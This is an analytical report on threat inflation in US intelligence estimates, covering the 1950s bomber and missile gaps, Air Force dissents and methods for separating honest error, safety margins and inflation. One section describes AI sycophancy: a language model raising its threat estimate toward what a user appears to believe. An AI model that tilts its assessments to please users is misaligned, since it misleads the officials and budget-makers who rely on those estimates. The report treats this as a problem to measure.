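# Threat inflation by military organizations and by AI systems that write threat assessments

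## What a threat assessment is, and when it counts as inflated

A threat assessment is a written judgment of what an adversary has, can do and is likely to do. Governments rely on these assessments when deciding how many weapons to buy and, at times, whether to go to war. Some have been badly wrong. In February 1960 the US Air Force projected that the Soviet Union would have 185 intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs, rockets that can carry a nuclear warhead from one continent to another) deployed by mid-1961. In mid-1961 there were 4 launchers. Both figures appear in an internal CIA history by Leonard Parkinson and Logan Potter, reprinted in Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a CIA collection on the episode.

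Threat inflation means stating a threat as larger or more certain than the evidence supports, in a direction that serves someone's interest. The size of an error does not show whether it was inflation. The US Air Force wanted missiles of its own, so it had an obvious interest in reporting a large Soviet force, and it estimated 185 Soviet missiles for mid-1961, when the actual number was 4. But its estimate was within the range of 140 to 200 that the US intelligence agencies had jointly agreed on, and its projections rose above the agencies' shared view only from mid-1962. The same difficulty now applies to AI systems, which intelligence agencies have begun to use in drafting, because such a system might reproduce the leanings of the organization that pays for it.

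### From collection to footnote

Garthoff's *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities* divides a threat assessment into the adversary's intentions, the forces it has to carry them out, and its doctrine for using those forces. American analysts in the early Cold War spent nearly all their effort on the forces and mostly assumed what the intentions were.

Threat assessment starts with collecting evidence, and in the 1950s the evidence on Soviet missiles was thin. It came from émigrés and returning German scientists, a radar in Turkey that monitored a test range, intercepted telemetry (the radio signals that a missile sends back in flight) and, after 1956, photographs from the U-2 spy plane. Analysts then had to work out what this evidence showed about the weapons programme. In August 1959, a panel of engineers and officers advising the CIA's director noted that the Soviet Union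 had test-fired 15 ICBMs since the previous November, fewer than the 20 to 30 they had expected. They correctly inferred that Moscow was not running a crash programme. Nobody in Washington knew that the Soviet leaders had also decided to limit deployment of that missile.

The next step is coordination, which produces a National Intelligence Estimate (NIE), the joint written judgment of the US intelligence agencies on one question. In the 1950s a small Office of National Estimates under Sherman Kent, a veteran analyst, was responsible for the drafts, and the armed services and other agencies sent in contributions. Interagency committees argued over the technical points, and the United States Intelligence Board, on which the agencies sat, gave final approval. NIE 11-8-59, the estimate that contained the figure of 185, took about six months. Kent borrowed Edward Proctor, a CIA economist, to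 work on it from August 1959, and the Board approved it on 9 February 1960.

An agency that could not accept the majority's figure could record its dissent in a footnote to the estimate. Major General James Walsh, the Air Force's intelligence chief, did this in NIE 11-8-59, giving higher numbers for the later years. He also disagreed about Soviet aims. The other agencies thought Moscow probably wanted enough missiles for a substantial deterrent and a pre-emptive strike, while Walsh thought it wanted decisive superiority. A careful reader could see from his dissent that the agencies disagreed about numbers because they disagreed about Soviet intentions. By August 1960, they disagreed so much that the next estimate in the series had 36 dissenting footnotes.

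Footnotes help only the people who see them. Fred Kaplan, a historian of nuclear strategy whose chapter Bird and Bird also reprint, writes that the CIA stopped sending NIEs to contractors after 1958. Analysts at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the Air Force, then got estimates only from the Air Force, and almost none of them knew that other agencies had made much lower ones.

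The Air Force's hold on the subject began well before the footnotes. National Security Council directives confined the CIA to economic and scientific intelligence and left military intelligence to the services. The CIA's director kept final authority over "national intelligence", but Garthoff notes that nobody had clearly defined where that ended and the services' responsibility began. Kent's office had to rely almost entirely on Air Force analysis of long-range bombers and missiles. Proctor's economists were entitled to the data on bomber production because their job was to work out what the Soviet armed forces cost. New directives widened the CIA's role only later. For most of the 1950s, then, the service that would buy the weapons to counter a threat also measured the threat. When its contributions were wrong and the other agencies accepted them, the errors became part of national intelligence.

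### What an adversary could do and what it probably will

Two estimates of the same arsenal can differ greatly and both be correct, because there is more than one thing to estimate. A capability estimate gives what an adversary could build or do with maximum effort, while a likely estimate gives what it will probably build or do.

Suppose analysts work out from photographs that a factory has room to assemble 10 missiles a month if two shifts work without a break. A valid capability estimate is then 240 missiles over two years. But other evidence suggests that the factory runs one shift and turns out 5 a month, or 120 over the same period. Tests and space launches use up 40, which leaves 80, and the army is building launch sites for only 50. The likely estimate is therefore 50 missiles ready to fire. The capability estimate is almost five times as high, though both start from the same floor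 plan. The analyst can raise it further by supposing that the adversary opens a second plant, as Air Force analysts did when they estimated Soviet bomber production. NIE 11-8-59 used similar arithmetic, tying the low end of its missile range to the output of one plant and the high end to two.

A threat estimate can mislead readers if it doesn't say whether it describes what an adversary could do or what it will probably do. In January 1960 Thomas Gates, the Secretary of Defense, told Congress that there was no "missile gap", because the agencies now looked at what the Soviets intended to do rather than what they could do. Senator Lyndon Johnson, who led the Senate's inquiry, wanted to know why the method had changed. Allen Dulles, the CIA's director, spent much of a hostile hearing explaining that the lower figures also reflected more evidence about Soviet decisions. The change of method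 was honest, but it looked like a trick to a suspicious senator. As a remedy, Roger Hilsman, who headed the State Department's intelligence bureau, proposed in a 1961 footnote that the National Intelligence Estimate give both the largest force the Soviet Union could have and the force it probably had.

### Where definitions of inflation differ

If a capability estimate is honest as long as it is labeled as one, an assessment must have some further fault to count as inflated. Scholars disagree about what that fault is, and especially about whether the author must intend to exaggerate.

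Kaufmann (2004), in *Threat Inflation and the Failure of the Marketplace of Ideas*, a study of how the US government argued for invading Iraq in 2003, looks for the fault in the claims themselves. He contrasts inflation with "ordinary conservatism" and gives four signs, any one of which will do:

- The claims go beyond what disinterested experts would credit as plausible.
- The author asserts the worst case again and again, on questions that have little logical connection with one another.
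- The author applies a double standard to intelligence, which favours the worst case.
- The reasoning is circular. Officials cited Saddam Hussein's hostile intentions as evidence that he had weapons, and cited the weapons as evidence of his intentions.

None of these requires a reader to know anyone's motives. Kaufmann also argues that officials picked intelligence on Iraq for its political usefulness, but he makes that case separately, from the record of what they knew and published.

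Thrall and Cramer (2009), in *American Foreign Policy and The Politics of Fear*, define inflation as an "attempt by elites" to create more concern than a disinterested analysis would justify, which does seem to require intent. They offer this definition as a baseline and report that several of their own contributors find it imperfect. The schools they survey disagree about it. Writers who stress domestic politics point to the bureaucratic, electoral and material rewards for raising an alarm. Psychological accounts allow for complete sincerity, since people can protect their own position while believing that they serve the nation. Constructivists, who trace perceptions of danger to a society's identity and norms, also have little need to assume deliberate exaggeration. Realists, who explain foreign policy by the insecurity of states that cannot read each other's intentions, doubt that there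 is much inflation to explain. In their view, leaders who focus on the worst case are coping with uncertainty, and it is usually impossible to say at the time which estimates are implausible.

A chapter from the Cato Institute, a libertarian research group, defines inflation as speech that gives an exaggerated sense of danger, and says it "need not involve lying". For example, someone could warn a beginner on a gentle New Hampshire ski slope about avalanches by telling true stories of skiers buried in the Canadian Rockies, without mentioning how unlikely an avalanche is on that slope. The chapter also argues that leaders who mislead on purpose are the main cause of national errors about threats, but it doesn't make intent part of the definition. Leaving intent out seems right, because a definition that required proof of it would exclude sincere but exaggerated estimates, which can also lead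 a budget committee to buy too many missiles.

Politicization is related to threat inflation but distinct from it. *Intelligence-Policy Relations and the Problem of Politicization* (Rovner, 2008) defines it as the attempt to manipulate intelligence so that it reflects policy preferences. It is direct when leaders reward or threaten analysts to change a conclusion, and indirect when they send tacit signals about the answer they want. A leader who wants to avoid a war can politicize an estimate by pushing it downward, and a service can inflate one without pressure from any leader. Current rules for American analysts address both problems. *ICD 203*, a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), requires that assessments not be "distorted by, nor shaped for, advocacy" of an audience, agenda or policy viewpoint. According to ODNI's *Objectivity*, the standards date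 from 2007, and the director approved a revised version in January 2015.

### Telling error, margin and inflation apart

The realists object that it is unclear who the disinterested analyst would be when the evidence is secret and the people who hold it have something at stake. We can do without such an analyst by comparing analysts who do have a stake, and by looking at many estimates instead of one.

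An estimate can be too high because its author made an honest error, deliberately added a safety margin, or inflated it. A useful measure is the signed error, which is the estimate minus the outcome. For the Air Force's mid-1961 figure, it is 185 minus 4, or plus 181. One signed error proves little about the cause, but a long run of them, together with the working papers, can distinguish the three causes.

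| Evidence | Honest error | Safety margin | Inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed errors over many estimates | Fall on both sides of zero, or trace back to one mistaken assumption | Run high by a similar proportion, whoever gains | Run high where the author gains, and less so elsewhere |
| Working papers | Hold the same figure as the final text | Hold a lower central figure and a reason for the addition | Hold contrary evidence that the author dropped or judged more strictly |
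| Authors with other interests, same evidence | Reach similar figures | Reach similar central figures | Reach figures that differ in line with their interests |
| Better evidence arrives | The estimate moves toward it | The central figure moves, and the margin narrows with the uncertainty | The estimate holds, or new reasons replace the old ones |

Estimates from the 1950s illustrate the first row. Garthoff lists some that were too high, on Soviet submarines, aircraft carriers and all-weather fighters, and others that were too low, on ground forces in the early 1950s, medium bombers from 1954 to 1957 and the production of uranium for weapons. Underestimating Soviet ground forces did not help the US Army's budget. Honest error is the easier explanation for the list as a whole, although one would need to sort the mistakes by the service that made them to be confident.

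Safety margins are harder to identify because the people who add them seldom write them down. Garthoff describes estimators who leaned toward the most plausible worst case because they thought an underestimate could bring disaster, while an overestimate would only mean too much insurance. Whether to prepare for the most likely threat or the most dangerous one was a choice for policymakers, but nobody asked them directly, so analysts sometimes made it for them. Undeclared margins also compound. If a collector, an analyst and a headquarters each add a prudent 20 percent without telling the next in line, the final figure is 73 percent above the original, even though none of them was trying to serve an interest. The official who reads that figure cannot distinguish it from an inflated one. Authors can avoid this problem by declaring the margin and giving the central figure beside it.

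An overestimate counts as inflation only if the evidence shows that the excess varies with the author's interest, being larger when the author stands to gain more and smaller or absent when the author gains nothing. It isn't enough that the mistake suited somebody, because almost any overestimate of an enemy helps justify some part of a defence budget. The four signs in Kaufmann, particularly the double standard, support such a finding but don't prove it, since an anxious analyst with no stake in the outcome can also fall into circular reasoning.

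The figure of 185 is not enough by itself to show whether the threat was inflated by this test. It lay within the agreed range, and during the missile-gap years the intelligence staffs of the State Department and the Joint Chiefs, which had less to gain from an Air Force missile programme, gave estimates nearly as high as the Air Force's. But the Army and Navy gave lower estimates from the same data, and they competed with the Air Force for money. To decide, we would need to examine the whole series of projections and how each service handled new evidence.

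### Language models, tuning, tasking and sycophancy

The AI systems in this report are language models, such as ChatGPT and Claude, which have learned from large amounts of text to write and analyse in ordinary language. A language model writes by repeatedly predicting which words should come next. With enough training, it can summarize a folder of reports this way or draft an estimate from them. Its draft can read like an experienced analyst's work even when the evidence doesn't support it.

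Tuning is further training, or selection among versions, that fits a model to a customer's purposes. Developers may train the model on examples of the work the customer wants, or on ratings of its earlier answers. The customer may also try several versions and keep the one it likes best. Such selection can change what a model tends to write even if no one made that change a goal.

Tasking means the question and instructions given to an analyst or a model. Suppose an officer asks a model, "How many missiles could this country field by 2030?" and pastes the answer under the heading "forecast". The assessment is exaggerated, even though the model answered correctly, because the officer asked for a capability estimate rather than the number of missiles the country will probably field.

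Sycophancy is a model's tendency to shift its answers toward what the user seems to want. A user who says he thinks the enemy is rearming fast, and then asks for an estimate, may get a higher one than a user who doesn't give an opinion. This is only analogous to the indirect politicization that Rovner describes, because a human analyst may fear for a promotion, while a model may have been trained on ratings that favored agreeable answers. The three-way test can be applied without deciding whether a model intends anything. Signed errors are as easy to compute for a model's estimates as for an air force's, and records of how the model was tuned and what it was asked to do can provide some of the evidence that an analyst's working papers would.

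## The view that services inflate to win money and missions

People who believe the US Air Force inflated the Soviet threat argue from a pattern, since a single figure such as 185 can't show whether it did. Throughout the second half of the 1950s, each armed service's estimate of Soviet forces matched what that service hoped to buy. Political scientists call this kind of explanation bureaucratic politics, meaning that a government's picture of its enemy comes out of bargaining among offices, each of which tends to hold the view that protects its budget and missions. This can happen without anyone lying, because an officer who has spent his career in bombers finds it easy to believe that the enemy is building bombers too, and his superiors have little reason to correct him.

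Some of the view's firmest supporters worked in intelligence. Bird and Bird, both retired CIA analysts, write that the worst exaggerations of Soviet strength came from "the branch of service likely to benefit". Parkinson and Potter, whose CIA history they reprint, say that the 36 dissenting footnotes of August 1960 supported the short-term interests of the services that wrote them. Kaplan describes Air Force intelligence officers as under constant pressure to make their estimates fit the service's budget, because a large Soviet bomber force guaranteed support for a large American one and a bigger share of defence money than the Army and Navy would get. Greg Thielmann, a former Senate intelligence staffer, is more cautious. He writes in the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny* that the Air Force benefited from inflated estimates but that its motives are hard to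 establish. He adds that the experts who judge a foreign weapon often work for the firm or office that would get the contract to counter it.

Some of Kaplan's best evidence concerns how the Air Force protected its bombers rather than how it estimated Soviet forces. By the late 1950s, RAND studies had persuaded Air Force leaders that a surprise attack could destroy the bombers of the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled most American nuclear weapons, on the ground. The Air Force could spread the bombers over more bases, keep some of them in the air at all times, or build hardened shelters for them. It adopted the first two options, which required more aircraft and wore them out sooner. It resisted the shelters, arguing that they might cost $10 billion and still not protect the bombers from radiation. Kaplan thinks the real objection was that shelters would have weakened the case for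 the other two programmes. If he is right, how seriously the Air Force took the Soviet threat depended partly on whether the remedy required more aircraft.

Time's *The Coming Missile Gap*, an article on the fiscal 1961 defence budget, reported that SAC's commander, General Thomas Power, had warned that 300 Soviet missiles could wipe out the American nuclear strike force within 30 minutes. He wanted to keep a quarter of his B-52 bombers in the air, at a cost of $1 billion a year. The Air Force also asked for $464 million to start work on a new bomber, the B-70, but the administration cut that to $70 million.

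### How an air show became 500 bombers

The bomber gap began in April 1954, when US air attachés in Moscow watched a rehearsal for the May Day air show and reported at least 12, and perhaps 20, of a new jet bomber that the Americans called the Bison. Air Force analysts reasoned that if so many were flying, the Soviet Union had probably built 25 to 40. On 13 July 1955, Soviet Aviation Day, the attachés counted 28 Bisons, in formations of ten, nine and nine. The analysts again assumed that the Soviet Union had built about twice as many as it had shown.

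Other accounts differ from Kaplan's on what flew past. According to the CIA's *The Riddle Inside the Enigma*, an introduction to declassified estimates of the period, the same ten aircraft apparently circled in different formations and looked like at least 20. Analysts then allowed for bombers under repair and estimated a total of up to 40. Those ten were probably all the Bisons that existed. Michael Krepon, in Arms Control Wonk's *The Bomber Gap* (2012), writes that ten bombers of two types passed the reviewing stand six times, for 60 sightings. Kaplan treats the circling as an unconfirmed theory. In all three accounts, though, analysts took a count from a parade and multiplied it. If there were really ten bombers and the attachés counted 28, doubling that count produced an estimate of 56.

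The analysts also estimated bomber production from the size of the factory. As Kaplan explains, they got the floor space of the Fili plant in Moscow, which built the Bison, from captured German reconnaissance photographs, and the attachés reported any extensions. Air Force Intelligence converted floor space to output with a "learning curve", a rule from American aircraft companies by which production rises at a predictable rate as a plant becomes more efficient. It assumed that the plant ran two shifts and that the Soviet Union would open a second plant once the first had reached its peak. On this basis it predicted about 500 intercontinental bombers by the early 1960s. Each assumption was reasonable enough alone, but the second plant did not exist and the analysts had no direct evidence of the second shift.

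The figure of 500 was also attractive because American targeting studies had shown that the Soviet Union would need about that many bombers to attack the targets it presumably wanted to destroy. Kaplan argues that the whole estimate depended on this belief about Soviet aims, and NIE 11-56, which the agencies approved in March 1956, gives him some support. In its foreword, which the CIA volume reprints, the agencies concede that their evidence was incomplete and sometimes fragmentary, and say they therefore based their forecast for 1959 partly on how Soviet leaders "may assess their future requirements". They were using a guess about Soviet needs as part of their evidence for future Soviet forces, which is close to the circular reasoning that Kaufmann lists as a sign of inflation. But the Air Force did not do this alone, since the State Department, the Army, the Navy and the Joint Staff were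 also parties to the estimate.

The agencies' bomber forecasts became much less accurate after the air show because analysts read too much into the new evidence. In 1954 the agencies projected about 100 Soviet jet heavy bombers by mid-1959, according to the CIA introduction. Kaplan reports that the 1956 estimate raised the possibility that within four or five years the Soviet Union would have 500 bombers able to reach the United States, and that the Air Force at one point predicted 600 to 800 Bisons. The Soviet Union built fewer than 100 Bisons and kept about 100 Bears, a slower turboprop bomber, in service through the Cold War.

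Air Force officers took their fears to Congress in 1956, when Senator Stuart Symington, a Missouri Democrat who had been the first Secretary of the Air Force, held three months of hearings on air power. General Curtis LeMay, then head of SAC, testified that the Soviet Union would be stronger than the United States from 1958 and might feel it should attack. According to Arms Control Wonk, the hearings concluded that the Soviets already had more bombers in the class of the B-52, the newest American heavy bomber, and would gain superiority in the air between 1958 and 1960 unless the Air Force got more money. The service asked for more B-52s to catch up.

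### What the U-2 found, and when

The White House turned those requests down because of photographs from U-2 flights over the Soviet Union. The CIA's once-secret history of the U-2 (1992) lists five such flights that July, between the 4th and the 10th. The first flew over Leningrad's shipyards and several airfields where the CIA hoped to count Bisons. The second continued the search past Moscow and photographed the Fili plant and the airfield where the Soviets tested the bomber. The Air Force had claimed that the Soviet Union had almost 100 Bisons. The July flights photographed nine long-range bomber bases, and the interpreters found no Bisons at any of them.

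Accounts of the episode differ on which flight to credit. In a popular version, one U-2 found 30 Bisons parked at an airfield near Leningrad on 9 July, and analysts worked out the size of the whole fleet from that count. This seems inconsistent with the CIA history, which places that day's flights over Eastern Europe, Ukraine and Belorussia and reports that a broken shutter ruined much of the film from one of them. The National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *U-2 Mission* credits the 4 July flight and several later ones. It seems safest to credit the July flights together. The interpreters did not finish their first pass through the film until the end of August.

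Bases that were empty on a few days in July are weaker evidence of how fast the factory was making bombers. To estimate that, the CIA used its economists under Edward Proctor, who had learned from other Soviet industries how to read serial numbers. According to Kaplan, they noticed in the attachés' photographs of Bisons at the Fili plant that tail numbers ended in 10 to 14, 20 to 24, or 30 to 34, but never in 15 to 19 or 25 to 29. Other markings gave the dates of manufacture, which left no time for the plant to have built aircraft with the missing numbers. The economists concluded that the Soviet Union built Bisons in batches of five. The Air Force had assumed batches of ten, so its production figure was about twice what it should have been.

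The Air Force replied that a few photographs were too small a sample. It pointed to the plant's floor space, the air show and the prevailing view of Soviet intentions, all of which were consistent with production in batches of ten. The argument was reasonable, and the CIA's director, Allen Dulles, hesitated to overrule Washington's presumed experts on aircraft. Army Intelligence sided with the economists, as the theory of bureaucratic interest would predict, since the Army competed with the Air Force for funds.

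According to the CIA introduction, the agencies significantly overstated bomber production until the end of 1957, more than a year after the flights. Secrecy was partly to blame for the delay. The CIA history records that the agency's security office kept U-2 material out of CIA publications and denied many of its own analysts access to it. Kaplan's explanation is less innocent. He says the agencies dropped the large bomber forecasts only after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in October 1957, when everyone could go on believing in a huge Soviet nuclear force made up of missiles instead of bombers.

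When the CIA began issuing lower Bison figures in November 1956 without naming its source, some members of Congress suspected that the Air Force had inflated the old figures to win appropriations. Others suspected that the White House had ordered the new figures lowered to save money. The Air Force and the White House did have these interests, but the lower figures came mainly from photographs and were closer to the truth. An estimate can suit the people who issue it and still be right, so it is hard to infer a motive from the number alone.

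### The missile gap opens

In November 1957, a month after Sputnik, the agencies estimated that the Soviet Union could have 500 intercontinental missiles by the end of 1962, or by the end of 1961 if it rushed. The United States expected to have 24 ready by 1960 and 65 by 1961. Kaplan says that no solid evidence supported the Soviet figure and that the Air Force had essentially changed "bombers" to "ICBMs" and kept the 500. The matching number is hard to ignore, but the agencies had already warned in NIE 11-56 that Moscow might concentrate on missiles.

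It is less clear that the Air Force disagreed with other estimators at this stage. Kaplan says the CIA's estimators agreed with it, but the Arms Control Association article describes a wide gap from the beginning, with the Air Force estimating 500 Soviet missiles for 1960 and the CIA estimating 100. If Kaplan is right, the Air Force's estimate was not higher than the CIA's in 1957, and an explanation based on the Air Force's interests can apply only to later estimates.

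The CIA's scientists, who tracked Soviet missile tests by radar and other sensors, were the first to doubt the estimate. By the summer of 1958 they had counted only six ICBM tests, and none for some time. Kaplan writes that Air Force officers feared for their own missile programme if the estimate fell, and that a rumour began to spread that the CIA was hiding other tests from its director, Allen Dulles. Thomas Lanphier, a former Air Force officer, took the charge to Dulles in August. Lanphier worked for Convair, which made the American Atlas missile and stood to gain from a large Soviet programme. A committee under an Air Force colonel, Earl McFarland, investigated the charge and found no evidence for it. The committee thought Lanphier's sources had probably included tests of shorter-range missiles.

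Lanphier still had a good argument. In Convair's experience, a missile needed at least 20 tests before it was ready, so the Soviet Union could not be about to field 100 ICBMs after only six. He concluded that the CIA was missing tests. The forecast could equally have been wrong, and over the following months Dulles and his staff concluded that it was, though they had no better figure to replace it.

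President Eisenhower was also sceptical of the alarm about missiles, because he had checked the earlier forecast of a bomber gap. In 1958 he asked his staff secretary, Andrew Goodpaster, to find out what had happened to that gap. Goodpaster read the old estimates, talked to intelligence officers and reported that the bomber figures had depended on a second factory that never appeared and on production rates that proved false. According to Kaplan, this made Eisenhower feel secure in resisting the missile alarm. Few others could compare the two forecasts, because hardly anyone in Congress knew how the first had failed.

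The agencies gave their first full forecast of Soviet missiles on launchers in NIE 11-8-59, which they approved in February 1960. Parkinson and Potter set its figures beside the number of launchers that later analysis established:

| | Mid-1961 | Mid-1962 | Mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual launchers | 4 | 38 | 91 |
| Community range | 140–200 | 250–350 | 350–450 |
| Air Force footnote | 185 | 385 | 640 |

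The Army and Navy favoured the low end of the range. The State Department, the Air Force and the Pentagon's own staff chose the high end until mid-1961, after which the Air Force alone went higher.

### Ninety-five suspected sites

If the Soviet Union was deploying missiles in such numbers, it needed launch sites for them. The Air Force had a long list of suspected sites, which it held closely. It briefed the other agencies on its position early in 1960 but did not give the supporting data to the interagency committee on missiles. McFarland, who chaired that committee, had to make what amounted to a formal demand to his own service. The committee eventually received the list, and a working group finished reviewing the evidence by 4 April.

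The group appears to have evaluated about 95 places. It confirmed one, the already known test range at Tyuratam in Kazakhstan. It rated no sites as probable, four as possible, twelve as undetermined, and the rest, nearly 80, as doubtful or negative. Nobody could identify an operational ICBM outside the test ranges.

The Air Force answered that the collectors were missing the evidence. This was hard to refute because the U-2 had not yet photographed large parts of the Soviet Union. Proctor and his colleague Roland Inlow, who led the CIA's work on missiles, asked American contractors what it takes to deploy a missile force and applied the answers to the Soviet case. Inlow worked out that 500 operational missiles would need many factories and up to 500,000 construction workers. Even a very secretive state would have trouble hiding all of them, and the analysts had seen no sign of such an effort.

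Intelligence officers at SAC went further than the Air Force staff in Washington. Kaplan describes briefings in which Generals James Walsh and George Keegan used charts and photographs meant to prove that the Soviets had already fielded missiles and hidden them in barn silos and medieval monasteries. By that reasoning, finding no missiles only showed how well the Soviets had hidden them. The claim also helped SAC justify a larger budget, because an unknown number of hidden missiles meant an unlimited number of targets, and SAC would need still more bombers and missiles to replace those it lost in a first attack.

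The Soviet Union shot down a U-2 on 1 May 1960, which ended the flights over its territory before they could establish how many missiles it had. By the next estimate, NIE 11-8-60, issued on 1 August, the agencies could no longer agree on a range and printed separate forecasts. For mid-1961, the Air Force predicted about 200 missiles and the Army and Navy about 50. For mid-1963, the Air Force predicted 700, the CIA's director 400, and the Army and Navy 200.

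Few people in the CIA or the Air Force took the Army and Navy's low estimates of the Soviet missile force seriously. According to Kaplan, one reason was that the two services seemed to have an obvious motive. A small Soviet force would deny the Air Force its chief argument for several thousand ICBMs and leave more money for the Army and Navy. The two services did stand to gain, but their estimates were also closer to the truth than anyone else's, and people dismissed them partly because they already believed that services bend their estimates to suit their budgets.

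### How the missile gap closed

The evidence that ended the dispute began to arrive that same month, August 1960, when a satellite in the secret Corona programme returned its first film. It held more usable photography of the Soviet Union than all the U-2 flights together. A mission in December took the first satellite pictures of an ICBM site, at Plesetsk in the north. Corona's images were coarser than the U-2's but covered far more ground, so for the first time analysts could hope to show that missiles were absent.

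A Soviet disaster also helped analysts revise their forecasts. On 24 October 1960 a missile exploded at Tyuratam, and later reports described hundreds of dead and injured. Analysts gradually worked out that the missile was a new type, the SS-7, and launches in early 1961 confirmed this. Every forecast so far had assumed that Moscow would widely deploy its first ICBM, the SS-6. But the SS-6 was enormous and used fuel that could not stay in the missile for long. With a better missile on the way, the Soviet Union had a good reason to build very few SS-6s.

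In the spring of 1961, Oleg Penkovsky, a colonel in Soviet military intelligence, met British and American officers and told them that the missile gap was a hoax. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, had boasted of a missile force that barely existed. Parkinson and Potter report that Inlow, in response, recognized that after three years of urgent intelligence collection the evidence for a large Soviet deployment "really hadn't been much".

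In June 1961 the agencies cut their estimate for that summer to between 50 and 100 missiles. The Army and Navy dissented with an estimate of "a few", and the Air Force with one of "at least 120". Satellite photographs from June and July then showed two launch complexes, far short of a large force. On 21 September the agencies put Soviet strength at 10 to 25 launchers and said it would not grow much in the following months. The Air Force dissented again, now arguing that the Soviets would deploy the SS-6 as a stopgap until the newer missiles were ready, and would then build those much faster than the other agencies expected.

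### Dividing the Air Force's error

If the Air Force inflated the threat for its own sake, as the theory of bureaucratic interest holds, its errors should include a part that agencies with other interests did not share. To look for that part, the signed error can be split at the midpoint of the community's range, which is taken as the common view. The distance from the actual number up to the midpoint is the error that the Air Force shared with everyone else, and the distance from the midpoint up to the Air Force's figure is its own.

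For mid-1961, the Air Force's error was 181. The community midpoint was 170, so the shared part is 166 and the Air Force's own part is 15. The same arithmetic for all three years of NIE 11-8-59 gives:

| | Air Force error | Shared part | Air Force's own part | Own part as share of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1961 | 181 | 166 | 15 | 8% |
| Mid-1962 | 347 | 262 | 85 | 24% |
| Mid-1963 | 549 | 309 | 240 | 44% |

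The Air Force's excess was small for the near future and large for the distant one, which fits the theory well. Test counts and site searches somewhat limited what anyone could claim for the following year, but very little evidence bore on 1963, so an agency's preferences could affect its estimate more. The later years were also the ones that mattered for the budget because, as Time explained, weapons took so long to build that each year's funding had to anticipate dangers well beyond that year. To justify more missiles for 1963, the Air Force had to forecast a large Soviet force for that year.

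The same pattern could come from sincere belief. Walsh's dissent stemmed from his view that Moscow had larger aims than the other agencies supposed. If two analysts start from the same few missiles but expect different building rates, their estimates will also diverge year by year. We can't tell from the table whether Walsh held his view because of the evidence or because he was an Air Force general.

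A better test is to hold the target date still and watch what each agency did as new evidence came in. The agencies forecast mid-1963 three times in sixteen months:

| Date of estimate | Air Force | Community | Air Force's own part of its error |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 1960 | 640 | 400 (midpoint) | 44% |
| August 1960 | 700 | 400 (CIA director) | 49% |
| June 1961 | 550 | 225 (midpoint) | 71% |

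Between the first estimate and the second, the working group reviewed some 95 suspected sites and confirmed only the test range, but the Air Force raised its forecast by 60. After the first satellite photographs, the news of a second missile type and Penkovsky's report, the intelligence community cut its figure by 44 percent and the Air Force cut its own by 21 percent. The Air Force also changed its reasons, arguing first that the collectors were missing the evidence and later that the SS-6 would serve as a stopgap. If a service is inflating a threat, we should expect it to barely revise its estimate in response to contrary evidence and to find new reasons when the old ones fail. People with strong convictions behave the same way, but the disagreement over Soviet aims excuses this pattern less than it excused a single forecast, because the other agencies also had convictions and revised their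 estimates more.

### Was the common figure independent?

The Air Force helped write the community's range and was among the agencies that chose its high end, so some of what the table counts as shared error may be Air Force error that the others accepted. The percentages for the Air Force's own part are therefore more likely to be too low than too high.

The Air Force's own share of its error is much larger if the Army and Navy forecast is the baseline. In August 1960 those two services predicted about 50 missiles for mid-1961, and the Air Force predicted about 200. The actual number was 4, so the Air Force was off by 196. Its forecast exceeded the Army and Navy's by 150, which is 77 percent of that error. The Air Force's own share of its error for mid-1961 is therefore 8 percent by one reasonable baseline and 77 percent by another, although the two figures come from estimates made six months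 apart. The second figure is probably too high, because the Army and Navy had a motive to forecast low. The arithmetic cannot narrow the range further, so it does not support a single percentage as the measure of Air Force inflation.

The Army and Navy figures are also the hardest evidence for the theory to explain. Both services stood to gain from a small Soviet missile force, yet they overestimated it. They predicted about 50 missiles for mid-1961, more than twelve times the actual number, and 200 for mid-1963, more than twice the actual 91. If self-interest had been the main influence on these estimates, they should have been too low. However much weight we give to the services' desire to take money from the Air Force, their mid-1961 estimate was still about 46 missiles too high.

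The Navy's low figures can also be explained without reference to its budget. Kaplan reports that Keith Brewer, who headed the Office of Naval Intelligence, had worked at the Oak Ridge nuclear laboratory during the war and could not believe that another country could repeat what he and his colleagues had done there. For years he doubted that the Soviet Union had exploded an atomic bomb. Under him, the Navy put the Soviet stock of bomb material at about a fifth of what the other agencies estimated. His scepticism was nearly right about missiles, and it happened to help the Navy in 1960.

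The State Department's high estimates are hard to explain on this view, because State had no missiles to buy. In August 1960 its intelligence chief placed the Soviet force somewhere between the forecasts of the CIA's director and the Air Force. In June 1961 State again dissented upward, estimating 75 to 125 missiles for that summer against the community's 50 to 100. The CIA also erred in the direction that suited the Air Force. In June 1959 Proctor and Inlow accepted as fact Khrushchev's claim that his factories were mass-producing ICBMs, although they would later do more than almost anyone to show how few he had. CIA analysts had a reason to disagree with the Air Force, since they were eager to break into strategic estimating, where Kaplan says "all the big action and excitement lay", but in 1957 and 1958 they mostly didn't disagree.

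Budget interests explain well why the Air Force's estimates of the Soviet force were the highest and the Army's and Navy's the lowest, but not why all the estimates were so high. They also explain well why the Air Force was reluctant to lower its own. Agencies that stood to gain from a large Soviet force, a small one, or neither all estimated far more than four launchers, so at least part of the cause must be something they had in common.

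## The view that high estimates are caution under secrecy

People who defend the estimators point out that the Soviet Union was hiding the weapons all the agencies were trying to count. They argue that if an adversary conceals its forces and boasts about them, and missing a real threat could mean losing a war, a prudent analyst will estimate high whoever employs him. On this view, the Army's and State Department's intelligence staffs had the same reason to overestimate Soviet missiles as the Air Force's.

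Sherman Kent made much of this case in February 1961, in a briefing note for the CIA's director that survives in CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970). He thought the agencies had fairly good evidence of how well the Soviet ICBM performed, because they had monitored its test firings, but their evidence on production and deployment was "fragmentary and equivocal". With a less important weapon, they could have declined to give numbers until they knew more, but Kent believed the ICBM was too dangerous for that. Estimators who must give a number without enough evidence have to rely on assumptions. Garthoff names the lack of information and the preference for worst-case assumptions as the two main causes of the missile-gap error.

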